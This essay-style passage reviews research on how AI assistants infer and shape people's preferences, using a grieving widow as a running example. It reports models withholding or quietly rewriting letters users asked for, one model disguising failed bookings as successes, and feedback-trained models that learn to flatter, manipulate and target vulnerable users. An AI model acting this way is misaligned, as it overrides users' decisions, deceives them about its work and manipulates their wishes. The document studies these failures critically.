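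Ruth might also break the condition. If she valued company a little more, she might go to the lunch club, but if she valued it much more, she might stay at home because every lunch reminded her of the company she had lost. As she valued company more, staying at home would become first less attractive and then more attractive, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

A bias can even make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with rewards in two directions. A rational person backs away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger one. If psychologists knew exactly how grief affects choices, an assistant might likewise learn more from Ruth's refusals than from a calm person's.

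### Newer tests with known answers

Recent studies apply the same method to language models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a test in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and has to infer the user's hidden preferences. Researchers can calculate what an ideal Bayesian assistant would recommend in each round and compare the model's recommendations with that. The comparison distinguishes poor reasoning from a lack of evidence, because even the ideal assistant may recommend the wrong flight in the first round.

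Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct biased ratings during training. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's answer reflects a bias, and the rating then gets its own reliability:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the threshold at which the system starts to discount a rating, and k sets how abruptly it does so. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a rating with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05, so it has little influence on the reward model. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the biased answer usually beat the correct one three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

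The test questions had undisputed right answers. In a famous one, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even with such clear cases, the researchers used 20 checked examples of each bias to find where the judging model's verdicts were backwards, and then reversed them. To supply 20 checked examples of refusals caused by grief, someone would first have to decide which refusals were mistakes.

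Preferences are also harder to infer when people are still learning what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a very simple rule will find such a person's favourite option in the long run: assume that they like best whatever they chose last. The rule relies on the person eventually choosing well. A machine that applied it to Ruth's second month alone would infer that she likes refusing invitations.

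### What people click and what they say they want

With real people, researchers don't know the reward function, but they can ask people what they think of the result. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In a preregistered audit, they compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected, which optimized for engagement such as clicks and replies, with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

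The algorithm showed people more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Although it had an enormous record of what people do, the algorithm was no better than a chronological feed at choosing political posts that users said they wanted.

Clicks, like inattentive ratings, can be misleading evidence of what people value because other things also cause them. Suppose the log-odds that Ruth clicks on a post equal its value to her plus its pull on her attention. A story about burglars who target widows has a value of −1 and a pull of 2, so the log-odds are 1 and she clicks on it 73 per cent of the time. A photograph of her granddaughter has a value of 1 and a pull of −0.5, so she clicks on it 62 per cent of the time. A system that treats clicks as noisy choices of the better option will rank the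 burglar story above the photograph, even though she values the photograph more.

Asking people what they want helps, since Ruth would probably say she didn't want to see content about burglars. Milli and colleagues also examined a feed ranked by what users said they wanted, and found less anger and hostility in it. However, it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with views they already held. People may truly want such a feed and still be worse informed because of it, so even their considered opinions are evidence of what they want but don't establish what they need.

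### Motives that people recognise in themselves

A more ambitious kind of system tries to work out why people do what they do. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method for inferring motives from ordinary computer use:

1. A program takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a language model turns them into plain observations. One might be that the user asked a chatbot to make a paragraph more theoretical and then called the result pretentious.
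2. A second model looks through a day's observations for patterns and contradictions, and writes "insights" about the motives behind them. One observation can support several insights, and some support none.
3. The model then does the same with the insights from different days, which helps it tell lasting motives from the mood of one afternoon.
4. Each final insight comes with the situations it applies to and the observations that support it.

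This system can connect events that have nothing obvious in common, whereas most earlier systems look for similar or recent events. For example, it inferred that one participant takes the initiative when helping others but avoids decisions about her own career.

Zhao and colleagues compared these insights with statements from General User Models, an earlier system that mostly reports facts and habits, for example that someone is applying for a doctorate. Nine people let the program watch their screens for at least four days and then rated 174 statements about themselves. In a second study, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Half of the proposals drew on the insights, and the other half drew only on facts about the task.

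| What people rated | With insights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the statement (−3 to 3) | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| Whether it reveals something important about them (−3 to 3) | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Immediate usefulness of the action (1 to 7) | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Whether the action addresses their underlying needs (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 3.84 |

One participant was writing a project report and tended to switch between websites when she felt unsure. The agent with insights proposed splitting her work into small tasks with planned breaks, while the comparison agent offered her an outline. The ratings for underlying needs suggest that people noticed this difference.

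The scores call for some caution. Participants rated the insights slightly less accurate, and although the difference could be due to chance, nine people are too few to rule out a real drop in accuracy. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of their character as very accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. This may partly explain why one participant said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. A harder test would have mixed in insights about somebody else and checked whether participants could tell the difference. Participants had also only read a proposal when they judged whether an action would address their needs, so it could not yet have changed anything in their lives.

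The system correctly inferred that one man's evenings of cooking with friends took time from his research, but its output also implied that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that he should cook less. Another participant pointed out that the system had only recorded her screen during spring break. More weeks of screenshots would help with the second error, but the first came from a view about how a person should live.

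A system like this might connect Ruth's unanswered messages from the lunch club, her long calls with her sister and the hours she spends looking at old photographs. It might conclude that she avoids groups because they remind her of being half of a couple, and she could say whether that seemed right. If it concluded instead that she stays in because nobody wants a widow at the table, she might agree because she believes that too. Her agreement would confirm her motive, but it wouldn't show that she can do without company.

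### When the record outweighs the request

Detailed information about someone can also mislead a model when that person changes their mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested this with six language models. Each model spent ten rounds advising an executive who had removed a senior employee. Depending on the conversation, the executive stayed confident about the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the whole conversation, such as an offer to take the employee back.

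Without the conversation, all five models that Yang tested wrote every letter, 130 in total. With the conversation, GPT-5.5 still wrote all 45, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro 44 each, GLM-5 34, Kimi K2.6 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4. Claude usually held the letter back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, and rarely refused outright. DeepSeek changed 29 of its 44 letters, mostly by adding apologies or conciliatory phrases that the executive had not asked for.

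When the executive invited an opinion, the models gave one based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases. All the models had formed a view, but they differed in whether they acted on it without being asked. In another scenario, a founder talked through a stock-market flotation, decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. They withheld it in 45 and announced a pause or delay instead in 36.

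Yang then studied how such substitutions affect people's actions. In an online experiment, 360 participants played investors who had publicly supported a startup and later told an assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant's replies were scripted. When it wrote the cancellation, 88 per cent sent it. When it wrote a letter suspending the investment instead, without mentioning the change, 75 per cent sent that letter and 12 per cent sent a cancellation. Eleven of the 45 people who sent the suspension still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, participants given the suspension letter felt no more pressure to change their minds than those whose assistant had obeyed.

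When the assistant objected openly, between 47 and 60 per cent of people went on to send a letter, but every letter they sent was the cancellation they had asked for. Just asking people whether they wanted to hear the assistant's view reduced the share who sent a letter to 61 per cent.

No real money was at stake, and many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling. Even with the obedient assistant, 43 per cent later said they would rather suspend. The executive in the Alex test gave no reason for the sudden reversal, and a good human secretary might have asked for one too, but would be in trouble for quietly rewriting the letter. Newer versions of these models may behave differently, but the scripted experiment doesn't depend on any of them.

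Suppose that after two months of refusals, Ruth tells her assistant to accept Thursday's lunch. An assistant with a firm picture of her as a private mourner might send "perhaps later in the year" instead, and she might not read the message closely. The assistant would make this error because its earlier predictions had been correct. The exception is when people ask for this kind of firmness. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, so he told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. He was delighted when it later refused his request for some. Ruth could similarly ask her assistant to always check with her before it cancels a visit from her sister.

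### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

If Ruth had a stroke and could not communicate, her doctors would probably ask a relative what treatment she would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which relatives predicted patients' answers to hypothetical questions about treatment. The relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing at random between treatment and no treatment. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

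The patients in these studies could still speak and answered the same questions, so predictions could be checked directly against their answers. But those answers record what people think they would want in a situation most of them have never been in. Someone who says at 60 that she would never accept a feeding tube may feel differently when she would soon die without one.

Ethicists first proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use statistics about what similar people choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as messages, other writings and past medical decisions, to estimate what that person would choose. Researchers could test it as they have tested relatives, by asking healthy people which treatments they would want and checking whether the model or a relative correctly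 guesses more of their answers without seeing them.

A model that beat 68 per cent accuracy would be useful, especially for patients who have no family. That would not settle whether to use it, because a wrong guess that ends a life differs from one that prolongs it, yet both lower the accuracy figure equally. Ruth's messages may contain very little about ventilators, and most of them date from a time when she had a husband to live for. She might also prefer her sister to decide, even if her sister would be wrong more often.

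In practice the relative is often the one typing. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how language models respond when a caregiver asks for something that is worse for the patient. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance, in which adult children asked about an elderly parent, parents about a child, or owners about an animal. The models gave appropriate advice at first in 88 to 96 per cent of cases, except for the small model Qwen 3 8B, at 74 per cent. A simulated caregiver then continued the conversation for up to five turns, either neutrally or while asking for the worse option. The table shows how often advice that had been appropriate became inappropriate:

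| Model | Neutral conversation | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41% | 75% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an acid-reducing drug for a baby who was spitting up milk, while explaining why the baby didn't need it. Most failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. Practical objections were especially likely to cause failures. When the caregiver also stressed how hard the proper care would be to manage, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 34 to 65 per cent.

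The exact figures probably overstate the problem, because another language model judged the advice. On a smaller matched set, that model and two medical trainees all found that the caregiver's wish raised the failure rate, but the model put the increase at 47 percentage points, while the trainees put it at 20 and 17.

For 112 of the elderly patients, Mishra and colleagues also tested the same poor request coming from the patient. The failure rate rose by 35 percentage points when the patient asked and by 33 when the son or daughter did, a difference that could easily be chance. A patient may have a right to turn down good care, but a son or daughter has a much weaker claim to turn it down on a parent's behalf, and the models barely distinguished between them. The models also rarely asked about the patient's wishes or recommended checking them. They did so in 13 per cent of the first inappropriate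 replies when a caregiver pressed for the worse option, and in 18 per cent of the final replies in conversations where care stayed appropriate.

Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, when the caregiver both pressed for the worse option and argued for it, the instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57 to 42 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40 to 32 per cent.

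Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld nearly every letter in Yang's test, while its successor often gave way in this one. The tasks are so different that the comparison proves little, but it suggests that developers can't fix both problems by making an assistant generally more or less obedient. Ruth's assistant would have to give way to Ruth about Thursday's lunch and resist her nephew if he wanted to cancel her physiotherapy.

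### What a test of needs would measure

Almost all these experiments score models on wants, or on motives that people accept as their own. The caregiver study comes closest to needs, since appropriate care protects health, and health is a need on nearly every account. But its models received a written description of the patient's condition, and clinical guidance had already established the right answer. The study tests whether a model sticks to a need when given the relevant facts, which is easier than discovering the need from somebody's diary.

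Since a need depends on what would happen without the thing, a test would have to compare people who get what the machine says they need with people who don't. Suppose a system examines the records of several hundred mourners and marks those it thinks need a weekly visit. Researchers then offer visits to half of the marked group and half of the unmarked group, chosen at random, and a year later count how many people in each have become isolated. The system's score could be

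(isolated without the offer − isolated with it, among the marked) − (the same difference among the unmarked).

If isolation falls from 30 to 12 per cent among the people a system marks and from 10 to 9 per cent among the rest, the system scores 18 − 1 = 17 points. Another system might mark people who become isolated whether or not anyone visits, so that their rate falls only from 30 to 29 per cent. It would predict isolation just as well but score 1 − 1 = 0, because it would pick out people at risk of isolation but not what they needed.

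The researchers should also record what each mourner wanted at the start, and how well the mourners and their families predicted the outcome. The most informative participants would be mourners who didn't want visits but whom the system marked as needing them, though they are also the most likely to decline them. A successful trial could show that the system identified a group that benefited from the visits, but not that any particular mourner had needed them.

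The result would also depend on what the researchers count as harm. After a year of weekly visits, Ruth could have more friends and sleep better, but still feel that she had broken her promise to mourn her husband in private. Researchers who measured only isolation would count her as a success.

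## Training experiments on systems that change what people want

A year of weekly visits or a year with her assistant could change what Ruth wants as well as how she is doing. This matters most for a *caretaker system*, an AI that looks after a person across much of their life by acting on its own estimate of what they need. If the developer measures success by how well the system satisfies Ruth's wants, the system can raise its score by giving her more of what she wants or by changing her wants into ones that are easier to satisfy.

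Suppose that some months after the funeral, Ruth begins to miss other people. Her assistant is good company in the evenings. It never tires, and it remembers her stories about her husband. By the following winter she no longer minds that the lunch club has stopped writing. Her satisfaction score is high, but it doesn't show whether her wish to see other people was fulfilled or faded. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that assistants fitted to one person carry this risk, which it calls *preference laundering*. The system seems to serve the user's wishes but has shaped them towards its own ends.

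### A model in which preferences can change

The standard assistance game keeps a person's reward function fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action a can alter θ as well as the outside situation s. The model therefore needs the probability of each next situation s′ and next state of mind θ′:

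P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob currently wants never to see them, but if he comes to believe them, he will always want to see more.

A version for Ruth might give the assistant two options each month. It can chat with her every evening, or stay in the background and just handle her messages. A month of chats leaves her content with the assistant's company, and a month without them leaves her wanting other people's. The monthly scores are invented:

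| | Ruth when she wants other people | Ruth when she is content with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chat every evening | 2 | 9 |
| Stay in the background | 6 | 3 |

The two versions of Ruth disagree about what the assistant should do. A developer has to decide whose scores to add up, and over a year the choice makes a large difference:

| Who scores the year | Chat all year | Stay in the background all year |
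|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she was at the start | 24 | 72 |
| Ruth as she is each month | 101 | 72 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 108 | 72 |

### Whose preferences should count

Serving Ruth's current preferences each month can reward the assistant for changing them, though it sounds respectful because she is the one living through each month. The assistant loses a little in the first month, when she scores the chats at 2, but gains 9 in every later month, so chatting comes out ahead from the third month on. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with two states of mind and no way back from the second, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward can be higher after it than without it.

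Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. An assistant that considered only the next month would leave Ruth alone in this example, but if the first month of chats were pleasant enough to score 7, it would start them at once. Clickbait works the same way, gaining a click now and losing trust later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Judging by Ruth's final preferences is worse, even though people often understand their lives better in hindsight. This objective ignores what she wanted earlier, so the assistant can score well by changing her into someone who approves. It would chat even if the whole period lasted one month, because by the end Ruth would rate that month 9. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded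 them.

Serving the initial preferences gives the answer most people would probably want here. But if the developer had recorded Ruth's preferences two months after the funeral, when she wanted nobody, the result would be value lock-in. The assistant might even steer her back to that wish after she had outgrown it. In another example from the paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

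Having an AI serve people's initial preferences doesn't even remove its incentive to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

The assistant could instead serve the preferences Ruth would have developed without it. This allows her preferences to change naturally but gives up on improving how they change. If she would have concluded on her own that nobody wants a widow at the table, the assistant would have to act on that conclusion. A stricter version forbids the assistant from moving her preferences away from their natural course. That rules out the evening chats, but also introducing her to a bereavement group that might have helped her enjoy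 company again.

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose acting only if every version of the person rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. Ruth as she was at the start would reject any month of chats, so the assistant stays in the background. It could still arrange a visit from her sister if both versions of Ruth would prefer that to doing nothing. The rule is safe but often forbids every action, as in Bob's case.

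A developer could also treat one version of Ruth as the right one, such as who she would be after ideal reflection, but choosing that version requires a standard of what is good for her, which the developer lacks. The developer could instead weigh the versions against one another. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a rational choice gives some weight to one's past, present and expected future values. If the developer gives equal weight to Ruth at the start and Ruth at the end, and none to any other version, staying in the background scores 72 and chatting scores 66. If the later Ruth gets 60 per cent of the weight, chatting scores 74.4 and staying in the background still scores 72.

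All these calculations assume that the developer knows every reward function and exactly how the assistant would change it, so better data about Ruth would not remove the disagreement.

### Training a model on users' approval

The model shows that an incentive exists, but not that training would find and exploit it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They repeated a short loop:

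1. The model talks to simulated users, played by other language models.
2. Each conversation gets a score for how satisfied the user is, and the best and worst count as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.
4. The updated model talks to more users.

The conversations were of four kinds. Some users described a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and liked replies that encouraged it. Some wanted to book a trip but could not see that the booking tool had failed. Others asked whether to try something harmful, and a fourth group sought agreement with their political opinions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme views.

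Most people who confide a drug problem probably don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first kind of conversation with a population in which most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to advise everyone else properly. Their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

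Such a small group is enough because the model can treat users differently. If it encouraged drug use with everyone, it would please 2 users in 100 and displease the other 98. If it can tell them apart, it can encourage only those 2 and please all 100. An assistant that has read Ruth's messages for a year has far more information about her than a short description of her character would provide.

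The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training, up to 75 per cent of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although the model did better on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem, and the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as before training.

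When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. So if a caretaker system says it is concerned for Ruth's well-being, that is poor evidence that it is serving her well-being.

### What simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment does not show how many real people are like those users. They describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. In it, users try something harmful, enjoy it, and then rate the chatbot more highly. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and it is hard to believe that no real user rewards bad advice. They saw the same pattern in larger models, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters.

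The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, which is the more important limit for Ruth's case. The model learned to find people whose approval was easy to win, but it did not change what anyone wanted over a period of months. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became too unstable for them to learn much.

Simulated users also differ from real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators act as customers in the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than the people did. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while groups of people compared with one another scored about 93.

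These differences could make simulations look better or worse than reality. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges to their position and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. One simulator pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time after both, so training a model on it would encourage flattery less than training on real people. Other simulators came close to real users. On the other hand, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for simulated audiences, points out that real people can check claims against what they know and punish made-up ones. Ruth, for example, could ring the lunch club to check whether it was closing, but she couldn't check in the same way whether she ought to miss it.

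### Evidence from real users

A commercial case suggests that the basic problem also occurs outside simulation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among several changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A small group of users had liked it in a trial, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

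In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But measuring satisfaction over a longer period also gives an assistant more time to benefit from changes in what people want, as in Ruth's third month.

Another remedy is to let people see the consequences before they rate the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping advisers on immediate ratings from a simulated customer. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, partly because the advisers claimed that products had features they lacked. The researchers then trained other advisers on ratings the simulated customer gave after seeing a likely outcome. In a test with 200 people, both kinds of adviser were rated about 3.7 out of 5 straight after the conversation. Once people learned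 whether their purchase met their requirements, the rating fell to 2.65 for advisers trained on immediate ratings and stayed at 3.71 for those trained on delayed ratings. The regret rates were 64 per cent and 23 per cent respectively.

The remedy works because the adviser's words cannot change whether a television has the right screen. But if a year of evening chats changes Ruth, her later rating of that year would have the same problem as final preferences.

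Direct evidence shows that talking with a chatbot can make people want to do it more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warm versions reported an average of about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and that difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

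So people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A developer who counted return visits would think Ruth's assistant was improving, but one who asked how much she enjoyed each evening would see a decline. The effects are modest averages, however, and people can want more of a chatbot's company without wanting less of other people's.

Commercial tests often measure this kind of return. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots over 15 versions. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4 per cent on one measure. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' judgments. It also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking, but used those predictions only to select training examples. This seems more prudent than training directly on the predictions, but the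 annotators were also choosing the more engaging reply. A week-long trial can't show whether a chatbot satisfied users' existing wish for conversation or increased it.

### Governing how preferences change

Any assistant that people use every day will influence them, so some researchers want to regulate the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that come from working out what one thinks, from changes a system should perhaps ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. In *Constructive Alignment*, the fullest proposal, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that a system should try to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits on how it changes the person. They have not yet tested these limits in an experiment.

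Their criterion for good influence over time is *reflective endorsement*. At the end of the period, the person judges how things went by the preferences they have then, and their dissatisfaction must stay below a set limit. Ruth's evening chats easily meet this criterion, because by the end she would change nothing. This test of influence is circular, because the influence shapes the preferences used to judge it. The limit on inner conflict has a similar weakness. If Ruth wants company but stays at home, she can resolve the conflict by seeing people or by ceasing to want to, and either would satisfy the formula.

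*Bounded influence* does better. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences Ruth would be expected to have at time t with the system and those she would have under some baseline, such as no system at all. Then

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

Suppose Ruth's wish for other people's company would stay at 6 out of 10 without the assistant, and the chats lower it by half a point a month. Over six months, its monthly distances from that baseline are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which add up to 10.5. A limit of 10 on the total would stop the assistant in the sixth month. It would also stop an assistant that helped Ruth enjoy company again at the same rate, because increases and decreases count the same. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps how far Ruth may be from the baseline at any moment.

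For systems meant to influence people, they allow a different baseline, such as a human tutor for an educational system. They also accept that leaving people alone is the wrong standard in cases such as addiction. For Ruth, the baseline might be what a good friend would do, which brings back the dispute about whether mourners need company.

The remaining two limits do not depend on Ruth's later approval. First, a system must not increase factual errors that shape what someone wants. This would forbid the assistant from telling Ruth that it missed her during the day, but would still allow pleasant and honest conversation. Second, when a system is unsure what a person really wants, it should preserve their options. The assistant would therefore have to keep Ruth's invitations coming. This second limit is probably the best protection of the five, though Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it.

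Asking Ruth at more than one point could strengthen the endorsement test. Before the chats begin, she could say which changes in herself she would welcome. Later she could learn how her wishes had changed, spend a few weeks with less of the assistant and more of other people, and then say what she thought of the changes. As with other adaptive preferences, a wish deserves more trust if it persists in better circumstances. She would lose something during the break if the chats were doing her good, so she should be free to refuse it.

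She may not notice the need for a test. In their simulations, Tomašev and colleagues describe *trust traps*, in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, although both have fallen behind the world around them. In the paper's formulas, at its standard settings, a person's values lag a steadily changing environment by 20 time steps without the assistant's influence and by 40 with it. The person and the assistant are 10 steps apart in both cases, so the person can't tell from how much they disagree that the assistant's influence is holding them back.

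### Teachers and friends

People change one another's wants all the time, often for the better. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that education should shape desire, and Carroll and colleagues note that the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot is to influence people. If a friend may coax Ruth back to the lunch club, it seems odd to forbid her assistant from doing the same.

We can't settle this from the scores alone. Suppose that instead of chatting with Ruth, the assistant persuades her to go to choir practice. She scores the first month at 2 and every later month at 9, and by then she would hate to stop. The numbers are the same as before, but many people would now call the assistant's persistence kind. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples, too, that a different story with identical mathematics can reverse our judgment.

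It is also not enough that the assistant gains from the change. A piano teacher earns more if a pupil falls in love with the piano, and friends like to be wanted. But a teacher's income hardly depends on any single remark, while training can adjust every kind of reply according to how well it scores. Teachers and friends also compete with other influences. Ruth's friend sees her on Thursdays, and her sister may say something different on Sunday. The assistant talks to her every evening and answers her invitations, so it can weaken the influences that might change her mind back.

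Maximising someone's satisfaction differs most clearly from meeting their needs when a good change makes them harder to please. A music pupil who learns to hear wrong notes, for example, may enjoy fewer concerts. Suppose the choir reminded Ruth how much she had enjoyed being among people, so that she scored her ordinary months at 4 instead of 6. An assistant that maximises her satisfaction would then have a reason to keep her away from the choir, even if she needed it. A good friend who gets Ruth out of the house accepts that they may see less of her afterwards. A developer could check whether the assistant likewise supports changes that lower its own score.

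## Trials and usage data on people who rely on assistants

Assistants like Ruth's now exist. In January 2026, Google began offering Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its assistant Gemini use a person's email, photos, searches and viewing history if the person switches it on. With this information, an assistant can raise a subject before the person asks. Most research on how assistants affect people's lives is still about chatbots that only respond when asked, so it covers a weaker kind of influence than Ruth's assistant would have.

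### Trials that give people a chatbot

People act on what chatbots tell them, though this doesn't necessarily make them better off. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so people don't follow AI advice blindly.

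In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI studied companionship by asking 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

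Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and also spent very slightly less time with others. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the holidays or the time of year. The differences between groups are better evidence, but they were small:

| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
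| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of open conversation | +0.03 | −0.06 |

If Ruth talked about her husband every evening, she might therefore end up a little lonelier but less attached to the chatbot. However, the figures are adjusted for how long people talked, which depended partly on the version they were given. People spent about six minutes a day with the engaging voice and just over four with text, so the adjusted comparison is no longer fully randomized.

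People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of others and depended more on the chatbot. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is the weakest evidence about causes because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose closest friend goes away for the month may talk to the chatbot more because they are already lonely.

Trials from 2026 suggest that the chatbot's manner and purpose matter too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested an app designed to improve students' well-being and reports some benefit to positive feelings such as calm, but no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. The paper concludes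 that flattering AI makes dealing with people feel like harder work. After using one, Ruth could find it harder to talk to her sister, who sometimes tells her things she doesn't want to hear.

### A trial that takes the assistant away

Seeing what happens when established users lose their assistants helps us judge whether people need them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the common services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

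Few of these people were looking for a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent, and only about 3 per cent of the conversation topics they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10), but there was no detectable change in how long they worked. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. By then the two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 each.

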